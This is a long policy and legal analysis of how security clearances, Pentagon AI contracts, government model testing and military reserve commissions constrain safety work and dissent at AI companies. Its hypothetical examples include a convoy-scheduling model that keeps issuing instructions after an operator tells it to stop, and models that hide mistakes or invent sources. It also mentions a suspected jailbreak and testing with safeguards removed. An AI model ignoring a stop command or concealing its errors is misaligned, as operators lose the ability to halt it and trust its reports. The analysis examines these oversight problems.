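OpenAI probably used "in the loop" loosely, since it also wrote that the researchers would "help improve systems over time". The phrase often has a stricter meaning, that a person must approve an action before a machine takes it. OpenAI didn't say how many researchers there would be, what level of clearance they held, or whether they would read the exchanges themselves or only summaries.

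OpenAI also did not explain whom a cleared researcher could tell about a serious fault. The researcher might be free to take it to the head of safety or the board, or might be limited to cleared colleagues on the same contract. The text also does not specify whether a researcher could stop a deployment. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms, but a model could give unreliable answers about a target without anyone breaching the contract. The researcher would then have to persuade whoever controls the safety stack to tighten it, or persuade the company to withdraw the model.

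The researchers may have such powers despite these gaps. Companies rarely describe their internal reporting lines when they announce a contract, and OpenAI may have settled the matter privately. But an employee considering one of these jobs can't learn from the published text what she could do with a bad result.

#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Most critics attacked the legal wording. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the AI research group Palisade Research, wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years involved a legal memo claiming compliance with the authorities OpenAI cited. An unnamed source told The Verge that the cloud-only rule offered little protection, because mass surveillance needs the cloud and much of the work of finding and tracking a target also happens there.

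Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the criticism most relevant to dissent. She told The Verge that the wording kept leaders' options open and "allows leaders also not to lie to their employees" if the Pentagon lawfully uses the model without the leaders' knowledge. If she is right, the cleared researchers might be the only people at OpenAI able to find out about such use, and what they are allowed to tell their managers would matter more than the wording of the red lines.

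Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that critics were treating one usage clause as the only barrier to abuse. She wrote that the Pentagon had let OpenAI decide how to build its models and what they would refuse, and had objected only to a company governing operations through usage policies. In her view, technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses.

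Mulligan has a point, since a model that refuses a request gives some protection even when lawyers disagree about what the contract means. But people have to maintain technical controls and notice when they fail, so her argument makes the cleared staff more important, and OpenAI has published the least about them.

Public criticism led OpenAI to change the published terms. On 2 March it added wording that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. It also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The Information reported that Altman, Mulligan and Boaz Barak, a member of technical staff who has worked on AI safety, tried to calm worried employees. People without clearances could object to the first version because they could read it, but they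 would not be able to read about a problem in a classified test result.

### Eight companies on classified networks

The Pentagon later made similar arrangements with most of the industry. On 1 May 2026 it announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had agreed to put AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle that afternoon, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists all eight companies. SpaceX's inclusion covers xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which had become part of SpaceX.

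Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for data classified as Secret, and Impact Level 7, a partly official label for systems holding the most sensitive material. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, so the announcement didn't mean that all eight had models running or staff in place that day.

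The War Department said the companies would "provide resources" for deployment. It did not mention cleared employees or safety researchers, and none of the other seven companies is known to have made a promise like OpenAI's. All of them will need some cleared people, but a model developer may not need many of its own. Amazon and Microsoft already run cloud services for classified data, and their cleared staff could operate another company's model. Claude first reached classified networks in a similar way, as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. In such an arrangement, the people who see a model fail may work for a different company from the people who trained it.

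Congress didn't have the terms either. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the department had told lawmakers only that the agreements allowed lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked for the full wording of all eight agreements, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May. OpenAI's published summary may therefore be out of date. None of Warren's ten numbered questions was about the companies' cleared employees, though the full contracts might show what those employees are entitled to see.

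### Testing models in classified settings

Cleared staff also work on evaluations, where their access is more directly useful for safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements "support testing in classified environments", according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

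By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This means officials who don't work for the developer, and hold no shares in it, can see a dangerous ability before the public does.

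It is less clear how much of a classified result reaches the developer's safety team. NIST said the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, so the companies must get some feedback. But if a test requires a model to find flaws in a real weapons system, the questions and correct answers may be secret. The government could then tell an uncleared researcher that the model scored too high but be unable to show her why. This is an inference from how classification works, and no public document describes such a case.

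OpenAI has created a job to manage this exchange with the government. *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* describes the role as a response to government plans for more national security testing and classified benchmarking. The lead would ideally hold a Top Secret clearance with SCI access and would help decide who gets access, what information OpenAI and the government share, and how they communicate findings. The job is in Global Affairs, OpenAI's policy department, but technical staff on its safety and security teams would often design the tests and interpret the results. The arrangement could work well if those staff are also cleared. Otherwise, a policy official would sometimes know more about a classified finding than the researchers responsible for fixing the problem.

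The evidence is much thinner for Google, Microsoft and xAI than for OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | Classified networks | CAISI testing agreement | Published evidence of cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Own agreement in February 2026; on the May list | August 2024, since renegotiated | Job postings; promise of cleared engineers and safety researchers |
| Anthropic | Earlier use through Palantir; not on the May list | August 2024, since renegotiated | Job postings; facility clearances |
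| Google | On the May list | May 2026 | None in either announcement |
| Microsoft | On the May list | May 2026 | None in either announcement |
| xAI | On the May list through SpaceX | May 2026 | None in either announcement |

Blanks in the last column mark details the announcements did not cover. Microsoft has been a military contractor for far longer than OpenAI and probably has many more cleared employees, but most of them may do work unrelated to AI safety.

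### The presidential memorandum on vetting and control

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It contains orders to the military and intelligence agencies on adopting AI, and two of its provisions are relevant to company staff.

The first concerns vetting. Section 4(c) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI from theft and other threats. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attempts to break into AI systems and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't define that last phrase, which could mean that agencies advise companies on running background checks or that they check names against their own records.

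Neither version would be a security clearance, and companies can decline. But such vetting could reach engineers who never touch classified work, such as those with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Checking them is reasonable because a stolen model could do serious harm. Still, an employee might hesitate to criticise the government if she thought an agency's opinion of her could affect her access at work. The memorandum doesn't specify what a company should do with an unfavourable result or how an employee could challenge one.

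The second provision, Section 2(c), directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the approval condition applies only to modifications or to all of these actions. The purpose is to let commanders plan operations without the risk that a supplier will withdraw a tool partway through.

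This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack. If a cleared researcher found a dangerous fault and OpenAI tightened a classifier in response, the government might treat the change as a modification that needed its approval. OpenAI could ask for that approval and would have a good argument, because the same section requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. But the government, as well as OpenAI, would then have to find the researcher's warning convincing.

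Section 3(b) also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's terms have been rewritten to match. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so uncleared employees can't read all of the policy that governs their company's military work.

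### The Commerce letter and Anthropic's foreign employees

A week after the memorandum, the government showed that it did not need to classify anything to control which employees could examine a model. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

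Showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, so export law can apply inside an American office. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer because it couldn't sort its users by nationality, and it also kept its own foreign staff from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

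Accounts of who was covered differ slightly. Anthropic and Fortune (2026) wrote of foreign nationals and non-citizens, while Homeland Security News Wire used the export law term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. An engineer with a green card could therefore have lost access under the first description but not the second. Anthropic hasn't said how many employees lost access or whether any of them worked on safety. Some probably did, because the company recruits internationally and sponsors visas.

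The timing made this especially a problem for safety work. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The letter gave no details, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. It examined a report that it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other public models could do the same things. Any foreign researcher who knew those safeguards well would have been unable to run the model to check.

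Anthropic published its disagreement with the order the same day, though a classified finding might have prevented that. The order limited the company's ability to investigate for less than three weeks. But the settlement covered only those two models, and Homeland Security News Wire warned that the government could do the same to any developer. The article also pointed out that a test for biological or cyber risks can release controlled information to the person running it. Safety testers who aren't US citizens or permanent residents therefore face this risk more than most of their colleagues, and the article described government help with vetting as a way to keep them in their jobs.

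### Safety staff and directors without access

Clearances impose a stricter limit, because the government ordinarily grants them only to US citizens. OpenAI can't put a foreign alignment researcher "in the loop" on a classified network, even if she knows the model well. A citizen without a clearance may wait months for one and would still need access to the particular contract.

OpenAI's job postings for work involving SCI and Special Access Programs show that it expects to have compartments inside the company. Nobody has published an account of how they affect its safety work, but the rules could keep safety staff from learning about problems. If a cleared researcher discovered that a model on a classified network invents sources when it summarises intelligence reports, she could tell the government customer and cleared colleagues on the same contract. But if the head of safety weren't approved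 for that contract, the researcher couldn't describe the reports or show the exchanges, and she might not be able to reveal that the project exists.

She could try to get around this by reproducing the fault on an ordinary system with made-up reports, then showing the results to anyone at OpenAI. The government could also approve an unclassified summary, or OpenAI could get the head of safety cleared. Reproducing the fault should often work, since OpenAI has said it won't give the Pentagon models without safety training, and a weakness in the military version will probably exist in the commercial one too. It is less likely to work if someone has trained the model further on classified data, or if the fault appears only with material nobody can imitate convincingly.

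Directors could know even less. The rules let a board formally exclude its directors from classified information, apart from the few officials who must hold clearances, so a company can do secret work that most of its board knows only in outline. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, whom The Washington Times (2025) described as a facilitator between spy agencies and AI makers. He may understand classified work better than the other directors, but his background doesn't give him access to a particular project, and if he had access, he could not share what he learned with directors who didn't.

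This could affect decisions about public products. If a board committee reviews a new model without knowing that its predecessor failed a classified test, it may approve a release that it would otherwise have delayed. A chief executive who knew about the failure might ask for a delay without giving the reason, but the directors would then have to trust him on the subject they were supposed to check. No public record shows that this has happened at OpenAI or anywhere else. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have disclosed which of its directors and senior safety staff hold clearances, so outsiders can't judge how likely this is.

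## What the law asks of an executive who is also an officer

A reserve commission adds legal duties for an executive who already owes her company honest judgment all year. Most of the rules that cover both jobs are meant to stop her from using her Army role to benefit the company. Almost none address the Army's influence on her decisions at the company, including those about safety.

### When military law applies to a reservist

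The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal law of the armed forces, and it applies to full-time soldiers at all times. Under Article 2 (10 U.S.C. § 802), it applies to reservists during active duty, which includes annual training, and during "inactive-duty training", the official term for shorter drills such as weekend sessions. Since 2019, it has also applied to reservists while they travel to and from drills, during breaks between drills on the same day, and overnight between drills on consecutive days.

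An officer who served only Detachment 201's 112-hour minimum would be under military law for about 14 days a year. Members can work remotely, and Article 2 doesn't require a reservist to be on a base, so a chief technology officer who joins an authorised drill by video call from her company office is probably subject to military law there. If she had a second session that afternoon, she could still be subject to it while chairing a product meeting between the two.

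A reserve officer is not subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice once her drills end. The rule is stricter for retired full-time officers, who stay under military law as long as they are entitled to retired pay. The Army can recall a reservist to face charges, but only for something she did on duty. A court-martial can't sentence her to confinement unless the Secretary of the Army approved the recall.

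If the Army called up the executive in a war or national emergency declared by Congress, *10 USC 12301* would let it keep her on active duty without her consent until six months after the war or emergency ended. While on active duty, she would be under military law full-time, and someone else would have to make the company's safety decisions.

### Orders and criticism of officials

An officer who refuses a lawful order while on duty commits a crime. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the President's rulebook for military trials, a lawful order must relate to military duty and can't interfere with someone's private affairs without a valid military purpose. A general could order an executive who is an officer to attend a briefing or rewrite a paper on drones. An order to release her company's model would very likely be unlawful, because that decision belongs to the company.

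The Army would have to rely on its contract with the company to compel delivery, or on a law such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to put defence orders first. Neither depends on whether anyone at the company holds a commission.

Article 88 of the military code makes it a crime for a commissioned officer to use "contemptuous words" against the President, Congress, the defense secretary and certain other officials. The maximum penalty includes dismissal and a year's confinement, and truth is not a defence. Prosecutions are rare. In 2021 Stuart Scheller, a Marine lieutenant colonel who had posted videos attacking senior leaders over the withdrawal from Afghanistan, pleaded guilty to this and other charges. He was on active duty, whereas an executive who is a reserve officer is not on active duty during an ordinary workday at her company.

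The article restricts insults much more than safety warnings. The manual advises against charging an officer for even emphatic criticism in a political discussion if it isn't personally contemptuous. It is not contempt for an officer to tell a general that a targeting system is unreliable, but it might be if, on duty, she called the defense secretary a fool for buying it.

Commanders can also order an officer on duty not to discuss a subject in public, but federal law bars them from restricting anyone in the armed forces from communicating lawfully with Congress or an inspector general. An executive might still say less than military law allows, to avoid losing her commission.

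### The conflict-of-interest crime

The main ethics rule is a criminal statute, the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 208*. It bars a federal officer or employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter if she knows that she has a financial interest in it. Her employer's interests count as her own, so selling her shares doesn't remove the conflict if she keeps her job. She can be imprisoned for up to a year for breaking the rule, or up to five years if she does so wilfully.

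Under section 208, giving advice counts as taking part, so the law still applies to the Army's executives even though the Army has stressed that they advise and don't decide. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office, the Pentagon's ethics office, gives the example of a meeting to review whether a weapons programme should continue. An adviser who works for the contractor, or owns its stock, could have a conflict there even if she has no vote on the contract.

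The law's main limit is that it covers only a "particular matter", which ethics regulations define as one focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them. Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways qualify, but a change in how all taxpayers calculate depreciation does not. The Army's choice of a language model for one division would clearly be a particular matter, and testing standards for the few companies that sell it such models probably would be too. An Army-wide strategy for using autonomous systems might not be, although it could be worth more to those companies than any single contract.

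Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) raised this problem in a letter to Michael Obadal, a senior director at the weapons maker Anduril whom the President had nominated as under secretary of the Army. He planned to keep $250,000 to $500,000 in company stock units. Warren argued that recusal wouldn't be enough, because some Army work could affect Anduril without meeting the narrow definition of a particular matter. She also noted that the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive branch ethics rules, strongly prefers officials to sell such holdings. Her argument is stronger for a full-time official with authority over the Army's operations than for a part-time adviser, but the same definition applies to both.

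Section 208 also has exceptions. Regulations exempt small shareholdings, generally up to $15,000 for a matter involving specific companies, which wouldn't help an executive with millions in her employer's stock. The official responsible for her appointment can waive the rule in advance by finding in writing that her interest is too small to affect her work. Anyone can ask the Army for a copy of such a waiver, although the Army may withhold parts of it. A reporter could therefore find out, without seeing the officers' confidential forms, whether the Army has given any of the seven a waiver.

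### Why the executives can keep selling to the Pentagon

Congress created the category of "special government employee" in 1962 for people who work for the government part-time or temporarily. It lets agencies use outside experts without making them give up their other income. As the Department of Defense's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024) points out, these experts are still government employees under the conflict-of-interest laws. Section 208 applies to them in full, but other restrictions are lighter.

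One of those restrictions bars outsiders from adding to a federal official's salary for government work, but special government employees are exempt. Another normally bars an official from taking pay to represent a company before the government. For a special government employee who serves no more than 60 days a year, it applies only to matters between specific parties that she worked on as an official. These rules are the legal background to early reports that the executives would not recuse themselves, such as *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025).

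Under 18 U.S.C. § 202, a reserve officer is a special government employee while on active duty solely for training, or while serving involuntarily. A reservist who voluntarily serves more than 130 days of extended active duty is treated as an ordinary officer under these laws. The Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird* (1994) summarises an appeals court ruling that applied the full ban on paid representation to a reservist who had passed the 130-day limit. Detachment 201's members are unlikely to come near that limit.

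Section 202 doesn't mention inactive-duty training, although much of a reservist's service may take that form. An older rule, quoted in Counsel Stack's *United States v. Harris*, provided that a reservist who is not on active duty is not a federal officer merely because of the commission. A defence lawyer could argue from these provisions that section 208 doesn't cover advice given during a drill. The argument is not especially strong, because the court in *Harris* thought Congress had intended the older rule to have limited application and refused to use it to narrow a different criminal law.

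Even if the argument succeeded, the Army could still discipline the officer under the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers reservists whenever they perform official duties. It is also unclear which rules apply to informal advice. The U.S. Code's *Gratuitous services of officers* allows the defense secretary to accept unpaid consultation from reserve officers on military matters. A general could therefore legitimately call the executive for help between drills, even though the executive had no orders and earned no pay. The ethics regulation probably covers such a call as an activity related to the executive's duties, but it is less certain that section 208 does.

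### Inside information and financial disclosure

Ethics regulations also forbid an official to use nonpublic information, classified or not, for her own or someone else's private gain. If she hears in a planning session that the Army will soon need software to control drones, she can't buy shares based on that information or pass it to her company's sales team.

This ban can also delay a safety fix. Suppose Army testers find that her company's model misreads maps, and one of them mentions it to her at a drill. Telling her engineers would let them correct the fault, but it would also benefit the company, so she should get the Army's permission first. The Army would probably agree, since it wants the model to read maps correctly.

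According to the Department of Justice's *Summary Government Ethics Rules Special Government Employees*, someone must file a public financial disclosure form if she earns more than the top grade of the standard civil service scale and expects to serve more than 60 days. Those at or below that pay level file a confidential form if their decisions could affect an outside organisation financially. For military officers, the public requirement starts at brigadier general, two ranks above lieutenant colonel. As lieutenant colonels, the executives did not need a Senate vote, and their forms are confidential.

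Securities law makes some of these executives' finances public anyway. MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, the watchdog group that complained to the Inspector General, found pay figures for Palantir and Meta executives in the companies' shareholder filings. It found none for OpenAI or Thinking Machines Lab, which were privately held. Even a public disclosure form would list only financial interests, not what an executive had promised a general or how she voted at a launch review.

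### Duties to the company

A senior executive owes her company a duty of care, which requires her to inform herself before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires her to put its interests ahead of her own. Delaware's courts shape much of this law because many large American companies are incorporated there. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that executives, like directors, must watch for serious problems in their areas and report them upwards. For a technology chief, evidence that a model fails to stop when instructed would normally count as such a problem.

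She wouldn't have to delay the release. Courts rarely overturn a decision that an informed executive made in good faith, even if it turns out badly. They could examine the decision more closely if she had put the Army's wishes ahead of the company's. Delaware judges have sometimes doubted a director's independence because of personal ties as well as financial ones, and a commission might be relevant in the same way.

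Such a case would be hard to bring, because a release that the Army wants usually earns the company money too. Shareholders would have little reason to sue until the model caused expensive damage. An employee who objected to the release, or a soldier who had to use the model, generally couldn't sue for breach of these duties.

### Rules that might protect a safety decision

None of these statutes or ethics regulations requires a reservist to stay out of a decision at her company because of her military role. Section 208 applies only when she acts "as a Government officer or employee", so it doesn't cover a product launch meeting. The closest rule forbids officials from using public office for private gain, which includes using a government title to pressure a subordinate into providing a benefit.

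That rule can apply to an off-duty reservist who uses her rank. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Advisory 14-03* (2014) gives several examples, while warning that it is not authoritative. The rule covers a reserve commander who asks for donations on unit stationery, even if she is not on military orders that day. It does not cover a reservist who wears his uniform to collect an award, unless he uses the occasion to solicit money for his unit.

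Suppose the technology chief tells her safety team that, as a lieutenant colonel, she knows the Army can't wait. Because she used her title, the rule against using public office for private gain could apply. If she wanted revenue for the company, she may have misused her office. If she sincerely wanted to help soldiers, there might be no private gain and probably no violation. If she had never mentioned the Army, the rule would not apply, even though everyone in the room knew her rank.

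Other protections apply whether or not an executive is in the Reserve. California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that a board committee could halt a release. An Army commission would not let a technology chief override either commitment.

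Federal ethics law allows a company to add a more specific rule, such as having another executive make decisions about any model that the Army plans to buy. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI are not publicly known to have such a rule for their reserve officers.

### A launch decision, step by step

Suppose a company is finishing a model to schedule supply convoys for the Army. In three of 200 test runs, the model kept sending instructions after an operator told it to stop. The safety team wants six weeks to find the cause, but the Army wants the model for an exercise in three weeks. The company's technology chief, an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel who is not currently on military duty, must decide whether to delay delivery.

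| Body of law | Requires | Permits | Does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military law | Nothing while she is off duty | Delay or release | Her wish to please senior officers |
| Section 208 | Nothing, since she is acting for the company | Delay or release | Her military role as a conflict |
| Rules on misuse of office | No use of her rank or inside information for private gain | A decision on other grounds | Influence that she never mentions |
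| Company law | An informed, good-faith decision, with serious problems reported upwards | Delay or release | Most risks to people outside the company |
| Contract and fraud law | No false claim for payment that hides a failure to meet the contract's terms | A request for a later date | A fault that breaches no term |

She can therefore side with the safety team without breaching her duties as an Army officer. A general can call her on Tuesday to ask for the model, but he can't order her to send it. The company might pay a penalty for late delivery, as it would under any other technology chief.

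Suppose she is on duty the following weekend, and the general asks whether the Army should use the model. The contract is a particular matter in which her employer has an interest, so she must decline to advise him. She must decline even if she would tell him to wait, because Section 208 also covers advice that would cost her company money.

Passing on the test result might also count as taking part, and a military lawyer would probably tell her to refer the general to the company's contract staff. She can't assure him that the model is ready if she knows it isn't, because a false official statement is a military crime. But she can lawfully say nothing about the fault. Whether he learns of it then depends on what the contract requires the company to report and whether its staff report it.

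The return to the company is harder to regulate. If she hears during the weekend that the Army will buy a competitor's model unless her company's arrives in time, she is not allowed to use that information to help her company. But no federal rule requires her to hand the launch decision to a colleague on Monday. She could approve the release and sincerely believe that the test results had persuaded her. An investigator would have trouble proving that the information influenced her, since an executive who had heard nothing might have made the same choice.

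She may hear concerns that are not commercial. A general might tell her that convoy drivers are at risk because the present scheduling system is slow. Any responsible supplier would want to know that, and it could be a good reason to move quickly. The law leaves her to weigh it against the fault. She may not weigh the two fairly, because she hears about the drivers from someone she respects and about the fault from an engineer she can overrule.

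### Reservists in other jobs

Detachment 201's defenders can fairly argue that the arrangement is more ordinary than it sounds. Its part-time advisers can't give their companies military orders, either on their own or on the Army's behalf. Airline pilots, surgeons and police officers have long served in the Reserve, and few people think their commissions make them worse at their civilian jobs. Engineers at weapons manufacturers serve too, sometimes in the same force that buys their products. Congress wrote reserve officers into the conflict-of-interest laws because it expected them to have other employers.

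This argument is mostly right about the law. A commission gives the Army almost no power over a company that it doesn't already have as a customer. An executive might be just as eager to please a general without spending a few weekends in uniform, especially with a large contract at stake.

The comparison with other jobs is less convincing for safety decisions. An airline captain has final authority over the operation of the aircraft under federal aviation rules, and a surgeon answers to a licensing board. If either took a dangerous risk to please the military, an independent body could end their career, but no equivalent body licenses the technology chief of an AI company.

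Seniority also matters. An engineer who serves in the Reserve usually works under managers who can review her judgment, so her military role has limited influence on a launch. A technology chief may make the final decision herself. If the chief executive or a board committee with access to the test results must also approve the release, the technology chief's position is much closer to the engineer's.

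## What a cleared employee may disclose, and to whom

Few legal rules address how a reserve officer should handle safety decisions at her company, but an engineer with a clearance must follow very detailed rules about secrecy. The engineer can lawfully object to almost anything, but the law restricts what evidence she can show and to whom. Those restrictions depend on who produced the information and sometimes on which agency is paying for the work.

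### What the government can classify

Most classification rules come from presidents rather than Congress. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, still applies. In September 2026, Lauren Harper treated it as the governing order in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, and no later order is known to have replaced it.

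The order, *Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or the vulnerabilities of national security systems. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it.

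Under the last condition, officials cannot classify a company's own commercial test results, even when a cleared employee runs the tests. If she ran the same tests under a Pentagon contract, they could classify the results because she produced them for the government.

It is less clear whether employees may disclose some company findings. A contractor who produces information that she believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials can also classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret. For example, the public might know that a commercial model hides its mistakes and that the Pentagon uses a version of it, but the fact that the version on a particular military network has the same flaw could still be secret.

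Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs it separately. The Act's definition covers weapon design data no matter who produces it, and the government has argued that this includes ideas private citizens develop independently. Courts have barely tested this argument. If the government is right, a researcher who checks whether a commercial model can help design a nuclear weapon could create a legally restricted document on a company laptop.

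The government can also produce classified findings about a commercial product. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company could therefore learn something about its own public model that it can't lawfully tell its users or most of its staff. Its own tests of the same capabilities would ordinarily remain unclassified.

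### The ban on hiding wrongdoing

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassing a person or agency. They must also leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

These rules protect safety warnings less than they seem to, because the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment depends on the official's purpose. A report that a targeting model fails in heavy rain could embarrass the Army, but an enemy could also use it to decide when to attack. An official could lawfully classify the report to keep it from the enemy, even if he was also relieved to avoid the embarrassment.

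Under the order, an employee who has authorised access to information and thinks its marking is wrong is "encouraged and expected" to challenge the marking. Agencies must offer an impartial review, protect her from retribution and tell her that she can appeal to an interagency panel. She must keep the information secret in the meantime.

A cleared employee may well have grounds to challenge a classification. In October 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, wrote that outdated procedures were leading to incorrect classifications, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice from August 2026 also described high error rates and frequent overclassification.

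People apply most classification markings when they summarise classified material or follow a written guide, without a new decision by an official. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million of these derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A researcher's test report from a classified network will probably carry whatever marking the contract's guide prescribes, even if nobody has considered whether the particular fault it describes needs to be secret.

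### What the nondisclosure agreement requires

A cleared employee signs Standard Form 312, a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, and promises not to give classified information to anyone until she has verified that the recipient may have it. The promise covers classified information in unmarked documents and in conversations. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must check with an authorised official before disclosing it.

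That duty to check could discourage more dissent than the outright ban. A researcher who has worked on both the commercial and the classified version of a model may not remember where she first saw a fault. Asking first would protect her legally, but officials or the company's security staff would then know she was thinking of talking to someone.

If a cleared employee breaks her nondisclosure agreement, the government can revoke her clearance, ask a court to block publication and claim any money she earns from the disclosure. But the agreement states that it doesn't override her rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower laws. Congress made this statement mandatory in 2012. She still has to work out which of those laws apply to her.

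The most serious criminal risk comes from the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793 of Title 18 makes it a crime to wilfully give information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it, if the discloser has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offence. The Act has no public-interest defence, and judges have generally kept defendants from telling juries why they disclosed the information.

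The Act is older than the modern classification system, and this section doesn't mention classified information, so in principle it could cover information without classification markings. But courts have limited it to information the government keeps closely held, which a company's ordinary test results would rarely be.

### Prepublication review

In prepublication review, the government checks what current and former clearance holders want to publish. Some OpenAI and Anthropic jobs require access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and people with that access sign an additional agreement that expressly requires them to submit anything that might contain or derive from SCI for this review. The agency has 30 working days to respond.

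Someone with only a Secret clearance has not made that promise, but her employer has agreed to follow federal security rules that bar contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a classified contract without government approval. An engineer could therefore put the company in breach by publishing a blog post about the contract, even if the post contained no classified information.

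The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court still let the government take all his profits because he had broken his promise and denied the CIA the chance to check. Three justices dissented.

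The ruling rested on a signed promise and a position of trust. An engineer at a software company would have both, though a court might treat her more leniently than a career intelligence officer. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the review system against five former government employees who argued that it was too vague and slow.

Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave criticism alone. Even if they do, a review that takes 30 working days would end weeks after the release of a disputed model due to go on sale next week. An author who disagrees with a deletion has to use the agency's own appeal process or sue. She can't use the classification challenge described above, because Executive Order 13526 excludes documents submitted for prepublication review.

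### The duty to report colleagues

Cleared employees must report certain information about one another, including illegal drug use, unexplained wealth, criminal conduct and an unwillingness to follow security rules. Their employer must also report adverse information, but not rumours.

If a researcher tells a cleared colleague that a model is dangerous, he doesn't have to report her, because a safety objection is not adverse information. He must report her if she adds that she might show the classified results to a journalist. She can therefore discuss the danger with him freely, but she can't safely ask him what to do if she fears that nobody inside will act.

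A hostile manager could also report an employee's persistent dissent to the government as a refusal to follow rules. The employee would have difficulty suing over the report, because a federal appeals court held in 1967 that a contractor was not liable for defamation for what it had told the government about an employee's security fitness. No public case shows an AI company misusing the reporting system this way.

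### Why a lost clearance is hard to recover

Thomas Egan worked at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal employees' appeals board could not review the reasons for the denial. The Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the executive branch is responsible for predicting who can be trusted with secrets.

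Courts have since applied the ruling widely. A judge may check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but will almost never decide whether the person was a security risk. An employee who thinks she lost her clearance because of her warning therefore has trouble getting a court to consider that claim.

Employees of Pentagon contractors get a clearance hearing inside the department. The government must give them written reasons, and they can call witnesses before an administrative judge and appeal once. But any doubt counts against them. The process can take months, and an employer may suspend or dismiss someone who can't do her job in the meantime.

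A cleared employee may face a more realistic threat from her employer, which can move her off classified work, than from revocation of her clearance. She would lose her access without a clearance decision she could appeal, and there would be less of a record.

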